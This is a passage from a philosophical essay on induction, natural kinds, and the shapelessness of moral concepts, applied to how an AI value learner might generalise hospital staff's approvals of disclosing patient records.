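Entrenchment depends on which predicates people have projected in the past, but it doesn't explain why so many of those projections turned out well. In his essay "Natural Kinds" (1969), the American philosopher W. V. Quine (1908–2000) looked for the explanation in the things the predicates describe. He proposed that a predicate is projectible if it is true of all and only the things of some kind. Two green emeralds are of the same kind, but a green emerald and a blue one are not, even if both are grue.

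A natural kind is a grouping that supports induction because its members share properties for an underlying reason. According to *Projectibility and Science* (Hatef, 2024), Goodman looked for entrenchment in language, Quine in human cognition, and later realists in the structure of the world. If the acts that people approve formed a natural kind, a learner would have a reason, independent of anyone's vocabulary, to extend past approvals to new cases.

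### An inborn sense of similarity

Quine argued that a child who hears "yellow" while looking at three yellow things can apply the word to a fourth only if yellow things already strike the child as alike. Expectations depend on the same sense of similarity. Someone burned by one flame avoids other flames, but not everything else that was in the room. Quine called these leanings innate similarity standards.

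Our sense of similarity might have had nothing to do with the way the world works, in which case our inductions would mostly fail. Quine explained their success by natural selection. Creatures that grouped things badly formed wrong expectations and tended to die before they could reproduce. In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he adds that the sense of similarity changes as a person grows up, and again under the influence of science.

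This looks circular, since the theory of evolution rests on induction, but Quine accepted the circularity. As the lecture handout *Natural kinds* (2016) explains, he thought nobody can demand a justification from outside science, and we can only ask how our species came to predict as well as it does. Hatef raises a similar worry about letting science pick out the projectible predicates, because scientists need some of them before they can start. He answers with philosophical arguments for the reality of scientific kinds, but concedes that these arguments must not depend on induction themselves.

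Even if we accept the circularity, natural selection does not directly favour green over grue, since creatures with either expectation would have survived equally well before t. A better biological argument is that an animal that saw grue directly would need something like an internal clock to switch its colour vision at t, and the clock would use energy without bringing any benefit before then. This argument relies on how eyes work, so it appeals to more than a feeling of similarity.

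Quine thought that science could improve on our inborn standards of similarity. "Color is king in our innate quality space", he wrote (quoted in Khalidi 2013, *Naturalizing Kinds*), but it counts for little in the universe at large. Chemists compare substances by their molecules, and biologists compare animals by their ancestry. Khalidi gives the example of vertebrates, which biologists first grouped by their backbones and later by their descent from a common ancestor. The group now includes some animals that have no backbone. Quine expected each mature science to replace the general idea of similarity with a precise relation of its own. Khalidi replies that the categories that remained would still deserve to be called natural kinds.

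Both parts of Quine's account give less support to moral verdicts. Selection may have shaped people's sense of which fruits, snakes and perhaps cheats are alike, but it did not act on how they handled medical records. Where selection did shape social judgment, it favoured whatever helped people to reproduce, which may have included partiality toward their own group. Moral thinking also has no obvious counterpart to the discoveries that led biologists to stop classing whales as fish.

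Quine's response to a puzzle from the philosopher Carl Hempel also bears on the hospital's consent rule. Hempel had pointed out that "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "All non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is an instance of the second statement, so it seems to be evidence that all ravens are black. Quine replied that the complement of a projectible predicate, meaning everything the predicate leaves out, need not be projectible. Non-ravens, unlike ravens, do not form a kind.

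The same may be true of consent. Requests with the patient's consent have much in common, while requests without it may come from a forger, a nosy neighbour, a doctor treating an unconscious patient, the parent of a baby, or a judge. If the requests without consent among the 1,000 verdicts come only from nosy neighbours and the like, the verdicts support "disclose if the patient consented" better than "refuse if the patient did not", although both halves of the rule fit every case.

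### What holds a kind together

Goodman observed that if one piece of copper conducts electricity, we have some reason to think that other pieces do too. But if one man in a room is a third son, we have no reason to think that the other men are. The philosopher Hilary Kornblith, whom Hatef quotes, goes further, holding that a single sample of copper is enough to conclude that copper conducts electricity. His view has support from chemistry, because every copper atom has 29 protons and the same arrangement of electrons, and this arrangement lets a current flow.

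An arbitrary class has nothing comparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) gives the example of a group made up of Trajan's Column, the number two and Julius Caesar. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions "round and green things", which include Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls. The two properties that members of this second group share are the ones we used to pick them out, and learning that one member is edible gives us no reason to think the next one is.

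Few kinds are as uniform as copper. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, Boyd (1991) calls a looser sort of kind a homeostatic property cluster. It consists of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause them to do so. No single property has to be present in every member. Tigers, for instance, share a build, a diet and a way of hunting because they interbreed, inherit similar genes and face similar conditions, but a three-legged tiger is still a tiger. In some cases there is no fact about whether something belongs to the kind, as with a population halfway between an old species and a new one. Boyd argues that a sharper definition of a species would be worse because it would hide the fact that species change gradually.

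Suppose zoologists discover that several tigers are immune to some disease. If the immunity comes from genes that tigers share, the zoologists can expect it in a tiger they have never examined, because the animal's other features show that it has the same ancestry. They should be more careful about a population that has been isolated for thousands of years. When an induction rests on a known mechanism, we have some idea of where it may fail, namely wherever the mechanism is missing or different.

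Applied to the hospital, this lets a learner work out when consent and signed forms will not occur together, which entrenchment could not do. They went together in the 1,000 requests because patients agree, sign a form and hand it to a clerk for filing. A forger produces the form without following this procedure, so a learner that knows the procedure can tell that a forged form is no evidence of agreement, even if it has never seen one. The learner still does not know whether the staff were approving the agreement or the paperwork. It can also dismiss the date rule, since nothing in the procedure will turn consent into a reason for refusal at t.

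The learner's knowledge of procedures also comes from induction. Boyd accepts this and argues that judgments of projectibility always rest on background theories, and that new evidence can overturn them, so no inductive method has a foundation independent of experience.

Unlike entrenchment, the account also gives grounds for criticising *People v. Hall*. The category "not white" was a good guide to whom the court would hear, but it had no causal connection with whether a witness was telling the truth, which is what a rule about testimony should track. Boyd allows that some social categories, such as "Jewish physics", only serve an ideology and have no underlying structure.

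Other philosophers question this reliance on mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carl Craver objects that scientists rely partly on convention when they decide whether two mechanisms are of the same type, or where one ends and the next begins. In *Natural Kindness*, Slater (2014) points to elementary particles such as up quarks, which all have the same charge and spin although no known mechanism holds those properties together. He proposes dropping the mechanisms and requiring only that the properties form a stable cluster. This account covers more of science but helps less with a forged consent form. In ordinary cases, a stable association between forms and consent supports the same predictions as a mechanism would, but we need to know why the association holds to predict how forgery would affect it.

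### Naturalness as a matter of degree

Valero (2023), in *Bare Projectibilism and Natural Kinds*, builds on work by Sören Häggqvist and drops every condition except projectibility, so that a category is natural to the extent that it is projectible. Projectibility has two dimensions, robustness (how few exceptions a category's generalisations have) and variety (how many generalisations it supports). Water does very well on both, and "discovered on a Tuesday" does very badly. "Pet" falls between "tiger" and "animal belonging to the emperor".

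Valero argues that a sharp line between natural and unnatural kinds hides these differences. Jade, for example, is two distinct minerals under one name, so many philosophers deny that it is a natural kind. But both minerals are hard and good for making tools, and we can project those properties across the whole class.

If kinds can be more or less natural, we can distinguish consent from paperwork even though the two are equally entrenched. Whether a patient agreed helps to predict whether they will later complain, go on trusting their doctor, or win a lawsuit. A form on file predicts most of these only because it indicates that the patient agreed. So consent supports a greater variety of generalisations, although generalisations about forms might be more robust in a hospital that keeps careful records.

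The obvious objection is that this doesn't explain why "water" projects and "discovered on a Tuesday" does not. If being natural just means being projectible, then calling water a natural kind only restates that "water" projects, much as the doctor in Molière's play restates that opium causes sleep when he credits its sleep-inducing power. Slater suggests a reply by distinguishing what the clustering of properties consists in from what accounts for it. Valero could answer the first question and leave the second to the individual sciences, with chemists explaining water and zoologists explaining tigers.

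That division of labour is a problem for a value learner, though it may satisfy a philosopher of science. A category is projectible to the degree that it works in cases beyond those observed. Before anyone has judged a forged form, the hospital cannot measure how well "has a form on file" projects to forgeries, so it needs some idea of why the category has worked so far.

Some projectible predicates hardly seem natural. A reader quoted in the blog post *Natural and Projectible Predicates* (2008) gives the example "tasty to alpacas". If alpacas enjoy one bale of a certain hay, they will probably enjoy the next. But the foods they like may have no chemistry in common that matters for anything besides feeding alpacas. The predicate is projectible because alpacas' tastes are fairly stable. "Acceptable to the hospital's staff" could be a predicate of the same sort.

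### What approvals might have in common

Whatever unifies a set of approvals may lie in at least three places: the acts that people approve, the people who judge those acts, or an institution.

Boyd defended the first option in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He holds that moral goodness is a homeostatic property cluster. Its members are goods that satisfy important human needs, including friendship, cooperation, physical health and control over one's own life. These goods tend to support one another, since people who trust each other cooperate more easily, and cooperation helps meet their other needs. Social arrangements and habits of mind help keep the cluster together. Acts are good to the extent that they promote these goods or strengthen the mechanisms that unite them.

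On this account, the hospital should refuse a request that relies on a forged form. Disclosure would take away the patient's control over private information, and patients who expect this tell their doctors less and get worse care. These reasons apply whether or not anyone notices the forgery. The same reasoning could favour disclosure without consent if a patient arrives unconscious and the surgeon needs to know about an allergy.

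Boyd also holds that "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster causally regulates how people use the word. In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons objected with a thought experiment called Moral Twin Earth, a planet much like ours where a different set of properties regulates the use of "good". If Boyd is right, the inhabitants mean something else by the word, so we don't disagree with them when they call an act good and we call it bad. But it seems that we would be disagreeing. The same difficulty would arise if engineers trained one reward model on each planet. Even if each model tracked its own planet's cluster perfectly, neither cluster would show which planet's inhabitants were mistaken.

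The second option is that human psychology is what unifies approvals. People share many emotional responses and much of their upbringing, so they react alike to new cases. Their response to a forged form depends on what they know. Staff will refuse if they spot the forgery and approve if they don't, so a learner that extends their actual responses will disclose the record whenever a forgery is good enough to fool them. The learner could instead follow how staff would respond if they knew all the facts, in which case it would refuse. But the 1,000 verdicts record only how staff did respond, so the learner would have to work out the better-informed response.

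Finally, consent may be a social kind, a category that exists because people maintain an institution. Boyd discusses a similar case, being legally married in New York State. The legal definition includes consent, a psychological notion that helps explain what people do, along with more arbitrary matters, such as who counts as properly ordained clergy. Such categories can still support predictions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that in many societies unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment.

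If consent is an institution, the forged form fails because the institution's rules make a forged signature void, even if nobody detects it. But the rules may also require written authorisation. If they do, a patient who agrees by telephone has not yet consented under them, and the hospital should refuse until the form arrives. On Boyd's moral account, the telephone call would normally be enough.

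Under all three options, the staff should therefore refuse a forgery they have detected. A record of such a refusal would rule out the form rule but would not show what unites the approvals. To find that out, the staff would need to judge cases such as consent given by telephone, or reconsider a forgery that had once fooled them.

Social kinds also change when people classify things. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people alter their behaviour in response to the categories others apply to them, and concluded that such categories are unlike those of nature. Boyd replied that this influence works through ordinary causes, so we can study it like anything else. In the hospital, it would be a practical problem. If the assistant discloses records whenever a form is on file, busy clerks may start collecting signatures without explaining the forms. The forms would then no longer show that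 patients had agreed, and the assistant's use of the rule would have weakened the connection the rule depended on.

### Whether a machine would find the same kinds

In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1987) sorts philosophical problems into those that AI must solve and those that it must evade, and puts this one in the second group. A baby who sees a black raven takes it as evidence about ravens and never considers the statement about non-black things, because the baby has no language for it. McCarthy suggests giving a robot a similarly restricted language for its hypotheses, inside a larger language with full logic.

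He also thought that Quine, who treated similarity as inborn, should have considered that some kinds might be inborn too. Children learn "apple" more easily than "yellow", despite their parents' efforts to teach them colours, which suggests that they pick out whole objects before they attend to colour.

If a robot's language were restricted so that its hypotheses could not mention dates, it could not adopt the date rule. But the designer who chose the vocabulary would then have made the projection for the robot. A hospital robot's vocabulary would also have to include forms, so the robot could still adopt the form rule. Modern language models, moreover, learn from enormous amounts of text, and no designer gives them a short list of permitted predicates.

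The natural abstraction hypothesis, which the AI safety researcher John Wentworth set out in 2021, suggests that this may matter less than it seems. It has three parts. First, most physical systems affect distant things only through a small summary of their details. A litre of gas contains a vast number of molecules, but for most purposes its temperature, pressure and volume are enough. Second, these summaries are roughly the concepts people use every day. Third, many kinds of learning systems will arrive at roughly the same ones. If this is true, a machine would have the concept of a tree for much the same reasons that people do.

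Wentworth and David Lorell made part of the idea exact in *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies* (2025). Take two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as a nurse's note of a conversation and the patient's own later account of it. Suppose one learner explains them with a hidden variable A, and once we know A, neither observation tells us anything more about the other. Suppose a second learner uses a variable B that can be read off from X₁ alone and also from X₂ alone. Then B is a function of A:

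B = f(A)

The reason is that once the value of A is fixed, the two observations are independent, but each still determines B. If B could still vary, we could infer it from the nurse's note and so learn something about the patient's account, which contradicts their independence. So B has only one possible value for each value of A. If both learners' variables meet both conditions, each can be translated into the other. "Whether the patient agreed" comes close to meeting them when the nurse and the patient are honest and remember the conversation well. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a version for variables that meet the conditions only approximately.

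The theorem assumes that the two learners already make the same predictions about the observations, so it does not apply when one expects emeralds to be green after t and the other expects them to be blue. It shows how learners who agree in their predictions could come to share concepts, but it does not answer Goodman's question of why they should agree in the first place.

Values may be less natural than objects in this sense. Information about a tree can be found in many places, including its shadow, its fallen leaves and the birds that nest in it, so almost any observer would benefit from the concept. Information about what people would approve is found mainly in people and in what they write and build. A model trained on human writing would need a concept of what people would approve, unlike an AI system that predicts the weather, so the hypothesis is more plausible for language models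 than for machines in general.

Disagreement is a further obstacle. If nine staff members approve of disclosing a record to a patient who asked for it, the tenth almost certainly will too. But if a patient has an inherited disease and does not want her sister to know, nine verdicts on whether to warn the sister may leave the tenth verdict quite uncertain. No variable that we could determine from any single verdict would then explain them all, so the second condition fails.

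Values also closely resemble other concepts. What people approve of, what they claim to approve of, what is good for them and what the law allows are all fairly natural concepts, and they agree about most ordinary cases. A machine might form all four as people do, and training could still attach its behaviour to the wrong one. On a smaller scale, training could attach it to consent forms instead of consent. "A form is on file" is an excellent natural abstraction, since the folder, the scanned copy and the clerk's register all show it.

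### Predictive features that people cannot see

The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts that machines will mostly pick up the same regularities we do. Buckner considers the possibility that they also pick up some that we miss. He points out that Quine's appeal to evolution gives only a pragmatic reason to trust our sense of similarity. It may explain why our groupings are useful, but it does not show that others are useless. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, so plumage that looks plain and dark to a person may have striking contrasts for another bird. A rule for which males attract females might look gerrymandered if a person stated it in terms of the colours people can see, even though it projects well.

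A rule that looks gerrymandered to us may therefore be projectible. The date rule still isn't, because there is no regularity behind it. But suppose the assistant starts to refuse certain requests because of a combination of the hour, the wording and the gap between two signatures, which looks arbitrary to the staff. The combination might be a good sign that relatives were putting pressure on the patient, or a sign that the clerk who judged those requests was tired. In either case, it could predict the staff's verdicts on new requests.

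One way to find out more, according to Buckner, is to intervene on a feature and see what changes. He used to cycle through a forest in Germany where the flickering light gave him migraines, so the jagged pattern in his vision was a perfect sign that he was in that forest on a sunny day. But taking a pill to remove the pattern would not have affected the trees. Similarly, the hospital could submit the same request at a different hour. If the assistant changes its verdict although nothing about the patient has changed, it was relying on something that does not matter.

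He also recommends triangulation, which means training several differently built networks and putting more trust in the features that all of them find. This can expose a quirk of one design, but it is less useful for detecting a proxy. If forms accompanied consent in all the training cases, every network could learn to rely on forms.

Invisible features also weaken the usual remedy for proxy rules. The staff can invent a case that separates forms from consent, but not one that separates out a feature they cannot perceive or name.

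Buckner's paper also describes evidence suggesting that networks and people have more in common than the networks' strangest errors imply. In experiments published in 2019, Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless-looking images that networks had labelled with confidence, and asked which label a computer would choose. People guessed correctly well above chance for most of the images. Zhou and Firestone concluded that the networks may share our sense of what things look like but be unable to distinguish what a thing looks like from what it is. A system with that limitation would do badly with forgeries, since a good forgery looks like the real thing.

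### Aligning concepts before values

If a machine's kinds might differ from ours, it seems sensible to compare them before teaching it what to approve, as Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) argue in *Concept Alignment*. A young child typically believes that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly, but they will disagree about which shares are fair because the child lacks the adult's concept of volume, and more verdicts about fairness would not fix this.

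One of their machine examples is a self-driving Uber car that killed a woman in 2018 as she crossed a road away from a crosswalk. They blame the system's lack of a concept of people who cross in such places. Another example is an image classifier that used "wolf" as a label for snow in the background. The wolf case is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers who built the classifier deliberately chose training pictures in which the wolves stood in snow. It shows that a label can attach to the wrong feature, but not that the machine had no concept of a wolf or could not have acquired one.

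The two failures need different remedies. A system that lacks the concept of consent needs to learn more about patients and what they understand, while one that has the concept but ties its approvals to forms needs cases where consent and forms don't go together. Reinforcement learning from human feedback could supply such cases, but Rane and colleagues point out that it works on behaviour, and that nobody knows exactly how the resulting changes affect a model's concepts.

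Rane and colleagues propose to compare representations inside models with human ones, to connect words with sight and touch, and to let people and machines correct each other's understanding in conversation. They also set the concrete goal of making talking with an AI system functionally equivalent to talking with a person. This goal fits awkwardly with an argument they take from Quine. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "temporal stage of a rabbit", and nothing the speaker does will settle which. They conclude that using words correctly is not enough and that the underlying concepts must match, but functional equivalence is still a standard for how words are used.

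We also can't easily settle what a concept covers before making value judgments when the concept is itself partly evaluative. Most people agree that a signature obtained at gunpoint is not consent. They may disagree about a patient who signs because her family would be upset if she refused, or one who signs because the doctor is in a hurry and she does not like to ask questions. To decide whether these patients consented, we have to decide how much pressure is acceptable, which is a judgment about how people should treat one another.

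## Whether approved acts share describable features

The hospital's records contain facts, such as who asked for a file, what the patient signed and what the doctor said. If consent is partly an evaluative matter, the requests that the staff rightly approve may have nothing in common that anyone could state in factual terms. A learner that sees only the facts would then have no shared feature to use in judging the next request.

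The thesis philosophers call shapelessness holds that the things an evaluative term applies to share nothing that we can state in non-evaluative terms. This claim is stronger than denying that approved acts form a natural kind. Round green things aren't a natural kind, but they share a description, and a learner could easily pick them out.

### How values depend on facts

Shapelessness is compatible with the idea that values depend on facts. Almost all moral philosophers accept supervenience, the principle that two cases cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way. If it was right to disclose one patient's record and wrong to disclose another's, the two requests must differ in some other way too. Roberts (2011) explains in *Shapelessness and the Thick* that most philosophers also think things have their value because of their other features, which is a stronger claim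 than supervenience.

Supervenience gives a learner almost no help with new cases. Suppose, as before, that a request consists of 20 yes-or-no facts and that no other facts matter. Supervenience then requires only that two requests with the same 20 facts get the same verdict. All 2ᵐ ways to extend the staff's verdicts meet this requirement.

Much of the debate about shapelessness concerns thick concepts, such as "kind", "brave" and "cruel". Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, compares them with thin concepts such as "good" and "bad". If someone tells us that Maddy is bad, we learn little except that they disapprove of her. If they tell us that she is wicked, we also get some idea of how she behaves. Philosophers disagree about whether we can separate the evaluation from the description. Roberts sets out the simplest way of doing so, with "tactful" as the example:

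x is tactful if and only if x is T, and x is good because it is T

If every thick concept had a matching non-evaluative description, a learner could work out that description from accounts of tactful, kind or cruel acts and use it to classify new ones. The learner could not do this if these concepts are shapeless, because no such description would exist.

### One scene, three verdicts

On three different days, a camera in a treatment room records the same scene. Two nurses hold a child still while a doctor pushes a needle into the child's lower back, and the child screams.

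- On Monday, the doctor is drawing spinal fluid because the child may have meningitis. This is painful but not cruel.
- On Tuesday, the doctor knows that the child is healthy and uses the needle as a punishment for biting a nurse. This is cruel.
- On Wednesday, the doctor suspects meningitis, but only because the laboratory has mixed up two blood samples. The child suffers for nothing, but the doctor has made an honest mistake and is not cruel.

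A learner that had only the recordings could not tell the three days apart. This does not show that cruelty is shapeless, because the recordings leave out what the doctor knew and wanted. The days differ in those facts, as supervenience requires, and once the learner has them, a simple rule fits all three verdicts: an act is cruel if someone causes pain while knowing that it will do no good.

The rule fails in other cases. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes the philosopher Margaret Little's list of acts that might be cruel, which includes kicking a dog, mocking someone who is easily hurt, and leaving a person out of a party by oversight. The rule doesn't cover the last act, because people who forget an invitation don't know that they are causing pain. We could widen the rule to cover pain caused by carelessness, but then the laboratory's mix-up on Wednesday would be cruel, which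 seems wrong. Defining cruelty as causing pain without a good enough reason sounds roughly right, but "good enough" is itself an evaluative term, so a learner that has only facts could not use the definition to decide whether it is cruel to make a frightened child finish a swimming lesson.

Extra facts can also reverse a verdict more than once. Väyrynen quotes an example from Kirchin in which refusing chocolate to a young child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but might be kind if the aim is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder after all.

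Such reversals appeal to moral particularists, who hold that there are no true moral principles, or that sound moral thinking does not depend on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* suggests Aristotle as their forerunner, because he held that moral generalisations are true only for the most part. Some versions of particularism entail shapelessness, because if all cruel acts shared some factual feature that other acts lacked, "acts with this feature are cruel" would be a true moral principle.

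The failure of a few short definitions does not prove much, though. A longer one might succeed.

### McDowell's outside observer

John McDowell gave a more general reason for doubt in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). His target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments express attitudes, such as approval, instead of describing the world. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, reconstructs his argument from four premises:

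1. People can apply some moral terms correctly or incorrectly, and do not use them just to let off steam.
2. If non-cognitivism is true, people who genuinely apply such a term are responding to a natural kind of thing, which exists independently of what anyone values.
3. If a term picks out a natural kind, an outsider could in principle learn to predict which new acts people will apply it to, without even trying to understand why they care about those acts.
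4. For at least one of these terms, no outsider could learn to do this.

So people genuinely apply at least one moral term that does not pick out a natural kind. McDowell concludes that non-cognitivism is false, because it implies that there is no such term.

A value learner does not need to settle the dispute over non-cognitivism, but it would face the same difficulty as the outsider. A system that receives only factual descriptions and verdicts is like an anthropologist who watches a community praise certain acts without trying to see the point of the praise. If McDowell is right, the system may do well on acts that closely resemble earlier ones but misjudge unusual ones, because only someone who understands the community's concerns can see what the praised acts have in common. More descriptions and verdicts of the same type would not solve this problem.

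McDowell supports the claim about the outsider with a thought experiment, but R. M. Hare did not share his intuition and thought the outsider would succeed. Hare argued that a hard-bitten person who places no value on kindness can still recognise the qualities that other people call kind and predict that they will use the word for someone with very similar qualities. Blomberg objects that Hare assumes those qualities are purely descriptive, which McDowell denies. Hare's hard-bitten person is also hardly an outsider, since he presumably grew up among people who valued kindness and has sometimes needed help himself. And McDowell claimed only that an observer must try to make sense of a community's admiration to predict it, not that the observer must share it.

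Even if outsiders do fail, the acts may still share a natural feature. Past uses of a term fit many rules, so an outsider could project the wrong one. Blomberg makes a similar point and concludes that McDowell's argument is weak for one that philosophers cite so often. According to Väyrynen, McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice, by showing that supervenience leaves room for shapelessness.

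### The argument from finite learning

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that approved acts must have something in common. They begin with a case in which our verdict reverses twice. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that breaking it saved a life, and we judge it right. Finally we learn that many more people died as a result, and we judge it wrong again. These reversals show how much our verdicts depend on descriptive information, though a particularist might also take them as evidence against principles.

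López de Sa (2008), in *Defending “Restricted Particularism” from Jackson, Pettit & Smith*, sets out their main argument. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be complete descriptions of ways the world could be. By supervenience, each description settles whether a given act X is right, so there is a list of truths:

If D₁, then X is right.
If D₂, then X is right.

The list is endless. If nothing united the descriptions on it, we could understand "right" only by knowing the whole list. But we learn the word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. So the descriptions must form a pattern, which Jackson, Pettit and Smith define loosely as whatever makes such projection possible. They add that a pattern nobody could detect would help a learner no more than having no pattern.

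This would be good news for value learning, because if people can learn the pattern from a limited number of examples, a machine might be able to as well. But a machine with only descriptions might still be unable to learn the pattern, or might learn it only after seeing an impossible number of cases.

### Descriptive, finite or short

People learn "right" from examples, but this does not show that the pattern they learn is descriptive. Jackson, Pettit and Smith consider the possibility that it is purely moral. They object that particularism would then be no more than G. E. Moore's century-old view that moral properties are a basic kind of their own. This objection makes particularism less original without showing that it is false.

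The pattern might also lie in people and not in the acts. Funny things may have nothing in common except that they amuse us. We can describe our amusement in factual terms, but we would not find it by studying only the texts of jokes. Jackson, Pettit and Smith call the moral version of this idea "restricted particularism". They object that moral argument depends on similarities between acts. For example, we ask people who defend abortion to explain why they oppose infanticide. López de Sa answers with David Lewis's theory that something is good if "we" are disposed to value it after suitable reflection. Here "we" means the speaker and everyone with the same disposition. People who argue about morality presuppose that they share this disposition, so they can reasonably ask each other why they react differently to similar acts.

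If restricted particularism is true, a learner has to model the people as well as the acts. It also has to identify whose responses count, and its verdicts have to change if those responses change.

The case that the pattern is finite is stronger. A human brain is finite and somehow gets from a situation to a verdict, so at least one finite procedure produces the verdicts people give. However, this procedure may use everything the brain contains, including memories of pain and the ability to imagine being someone else. It also produces people's mistakes, so its pattern is in what people call cruel, which may differ from what is cruel.

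The argument doesn't show that the pattern is short. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reports Jay Garfield's objection that people could learn a pattern only if it were short and clear, and that somebody should then have managed to state it. This requirement seems too strict. People recognise their friends' faces without being able to say how, so people can learn a pattern that nobody can put into words.

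The length of a rule still makes a great difference to a learner. By the earlier learning-theory formula, if the rule fits into 100 bits, about 1,500 verdicts are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 5%, with a 1% risk of being misled by an unlucky sample. If the rule takes a million bits, the same guarantee requires nearly 14 million verdicts.

Children learn to use "cruel" from far fewer examples than that. They presumably start with much of what they need, such as knowing what it is like to be hurt, so the rule may be short for them even if it would be very long when written in terms of physics. A machine that started with only physical descriptions might therefore need millions of examples to learn a word that a five-year-old uses well.

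### Tsu's defence of shapelessness

Tsu argues that people could learn moral terms even if the acts they describe had no common feature. He compares moral terms with "game", Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a word whose instances have only a family resemblance. One game may resemble a second in one respect, and the second may resemble a third in another, without any feature being common to all games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that games still share the disjunctive feature of having F₁ or F₂ or F₃. Tsu answers that a disjunction is trivial if it merely lists the instances, and that Jackson, Pettit and Smith have not produced one that does more.

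He offers other explanations of how people learn such words. Eleanor Rosch's experiments in the 1970s suggested that people learn a category from its typical members, since they recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin as one. John Horty proposes that people learn defaults, which are generalisations with exceptions. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that it flies, but we withdraw the inference if we then hear that it is a penguin.

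Both theories explain how people could apply a category whose members share no single feature. But resemblance to typical members and defaults are still patterns in the loose sense that Jackson, Pettit and Smith use, because people can use them to judge new cases. If the typical features are factual, a machine could learn them too. The theories therefore help to show that a category can lack a definition, but not that an outsider could not learn it.

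Tsu's third explanation, which he takes from McDowell, is a bigger problem for the outsider. On this account, people learn a moral term by coming to share a way of life. Tsu's example is a Chinese man, no longer young, who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his elderly parents. Someone who knows the tradition sees this as filial piety, but an outsider could watch several such performances, notice everything they had in common, and still not know why they counted as piety or what else would.

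Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue from what they regard as a platitude, that a word applies to things because of how those things are. If right acts were "a mess" at the factual level, they say, it would be incredible that we apply the word "right" to them so consistently. Tsu replies that people can consistently follow a rule that groups very different things, and gives "jade" and "grue" as examples.

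The example of grue seems to help his opponents. We can follow the rule for "grue" once someone states it, but nobody could learn it from the emeralds examined before t, because they fit "green" just as well. "Grue" is therefore not one of the words that people learn from examples, which are the words the argument from finite learning is about.

Tsu's objection is stronger when he asks what Jackson, Pettit and Smith mean by "similar". The two minerals called jade are alike in hardness but different in chemistry, so we cannot say whether "jade" groups similar things without a standard of similarity. But this also makes it harder to say that right acts are *not* similar. A learner can only judge whether they are similar by the standards it has, so the dispute over shapelessness becomes a question about inductive bias. Tsu calls his defence limited. He claims only that Jackson, Pettit and Smith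 have not refuted the idea that moral terms are shapeless.

### Whether value is a special case

Väyrynen mainly asks whether shapelessness has anything to do with value, rather than whether it is true. He begins by separating two claims that people often confuse. One is that the meaning of an evaluative word does not contain a factual description. The other is that the things the word applies to have no factual feature in common. A utilitarian can accept the first claim and reject the second. Even if "right" does not mean "maximises happiness", every right act might maximise happiness, and a learner could then use this feature to identify right acts.

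The main evidence for shapelessness is what philosophers call outrunning. However many cruel acts we describe in factual terms, someone who doesn't understand "cruel" cannot reliably tell from those descriptions whether the next act is cruel. Väyrynen points out that the same seems true of many words that have no evaluative content. Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "horse", "red" or "painful" that avoids the word itself or an equivalent. In biology, removing a gene may leave an animal's development unaffected because other genes have the same function, so biologists may be unable to say in molecular terms what all examples of some bodily structure share. According to Väyrynen, outrunning shows at most that we cannot reduce cruelty to something that doesn't involve cruelty, and it does not show that evaluation is the reason.

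McDowell might welcome this result, since he thought that even continuing a series of numbers depends on inclinations people acquire in training. But it weakens the claim that machines face a special difficulty with values. Image classifiers can identify horses in new photographs from the brightness and colour of pixels, although nobody has given them a definition of a horse in those terms. So machines can learn a category from examples even if no definition we can write captures it fully.

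Horses resemble one another because they share ancestors, but cruel acts may have no comparable reason to resemble one another. Väyrynen's argument removes one reason for pessimism about "cruel", but it doesn't show that the word is as easy to learn as "horse".

### Coherence with known verdicts

Even if a learner can extend particular terms, it may have trouble checking the results. In science, new claims have to fit with what we already know. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) begins with a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that true things are connected in a "web of truth" into which lies do not fit. Queloz calls this property systematicity. It requires truths to be consistent (they do not contradict one another) and coherent (we can infer some of them from others).

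Systematicity would help a learner fill gaps and find errors. For example, if we know that a noughts-and-crosses grid contains exactly one x, and that it is not in the top row, the bottom row or the right-hand square of the middle row, we can infer that it is not in the right-hand column. If a patient's file lists two different blood groups, at least one entry must be wrong, and the parents' blood groups may show which.

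Queloz doubts that truths about value fit together in this way. He draws on value pluralism, a view associated with Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams. Pluralists hold that there are many distinct values, that some conflict, and that there is often no common scale for weighing them. In the earlier case of the patient with an inherited disease who does not want her sister to know, the sister's health is a reason to tell the sister, and the patient's privacy is a reason not to. Neither reason is a mistake, and whichever the staff act on, they may rightly regret what they gave up. By contrast, when two beliefs about blood groups conflict, we give one up and have nothing to regret.

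A learner that treats every conflict as an error may therefore discard something true. Queloz criticises a project that extracted moral requirements from a language model and then filtered them to make them consistent. He argues that if our values really do conflict, such filtering distorts them. He accepts that a system can represent the conflict instead. Kaleido, a 2024 model, lists the values that bear on a situation, such as honesty and a friend's well-being when someone lies to protect that friend's feelings. But he thinks this does not help the model work out verdicts that are missing from its training data.

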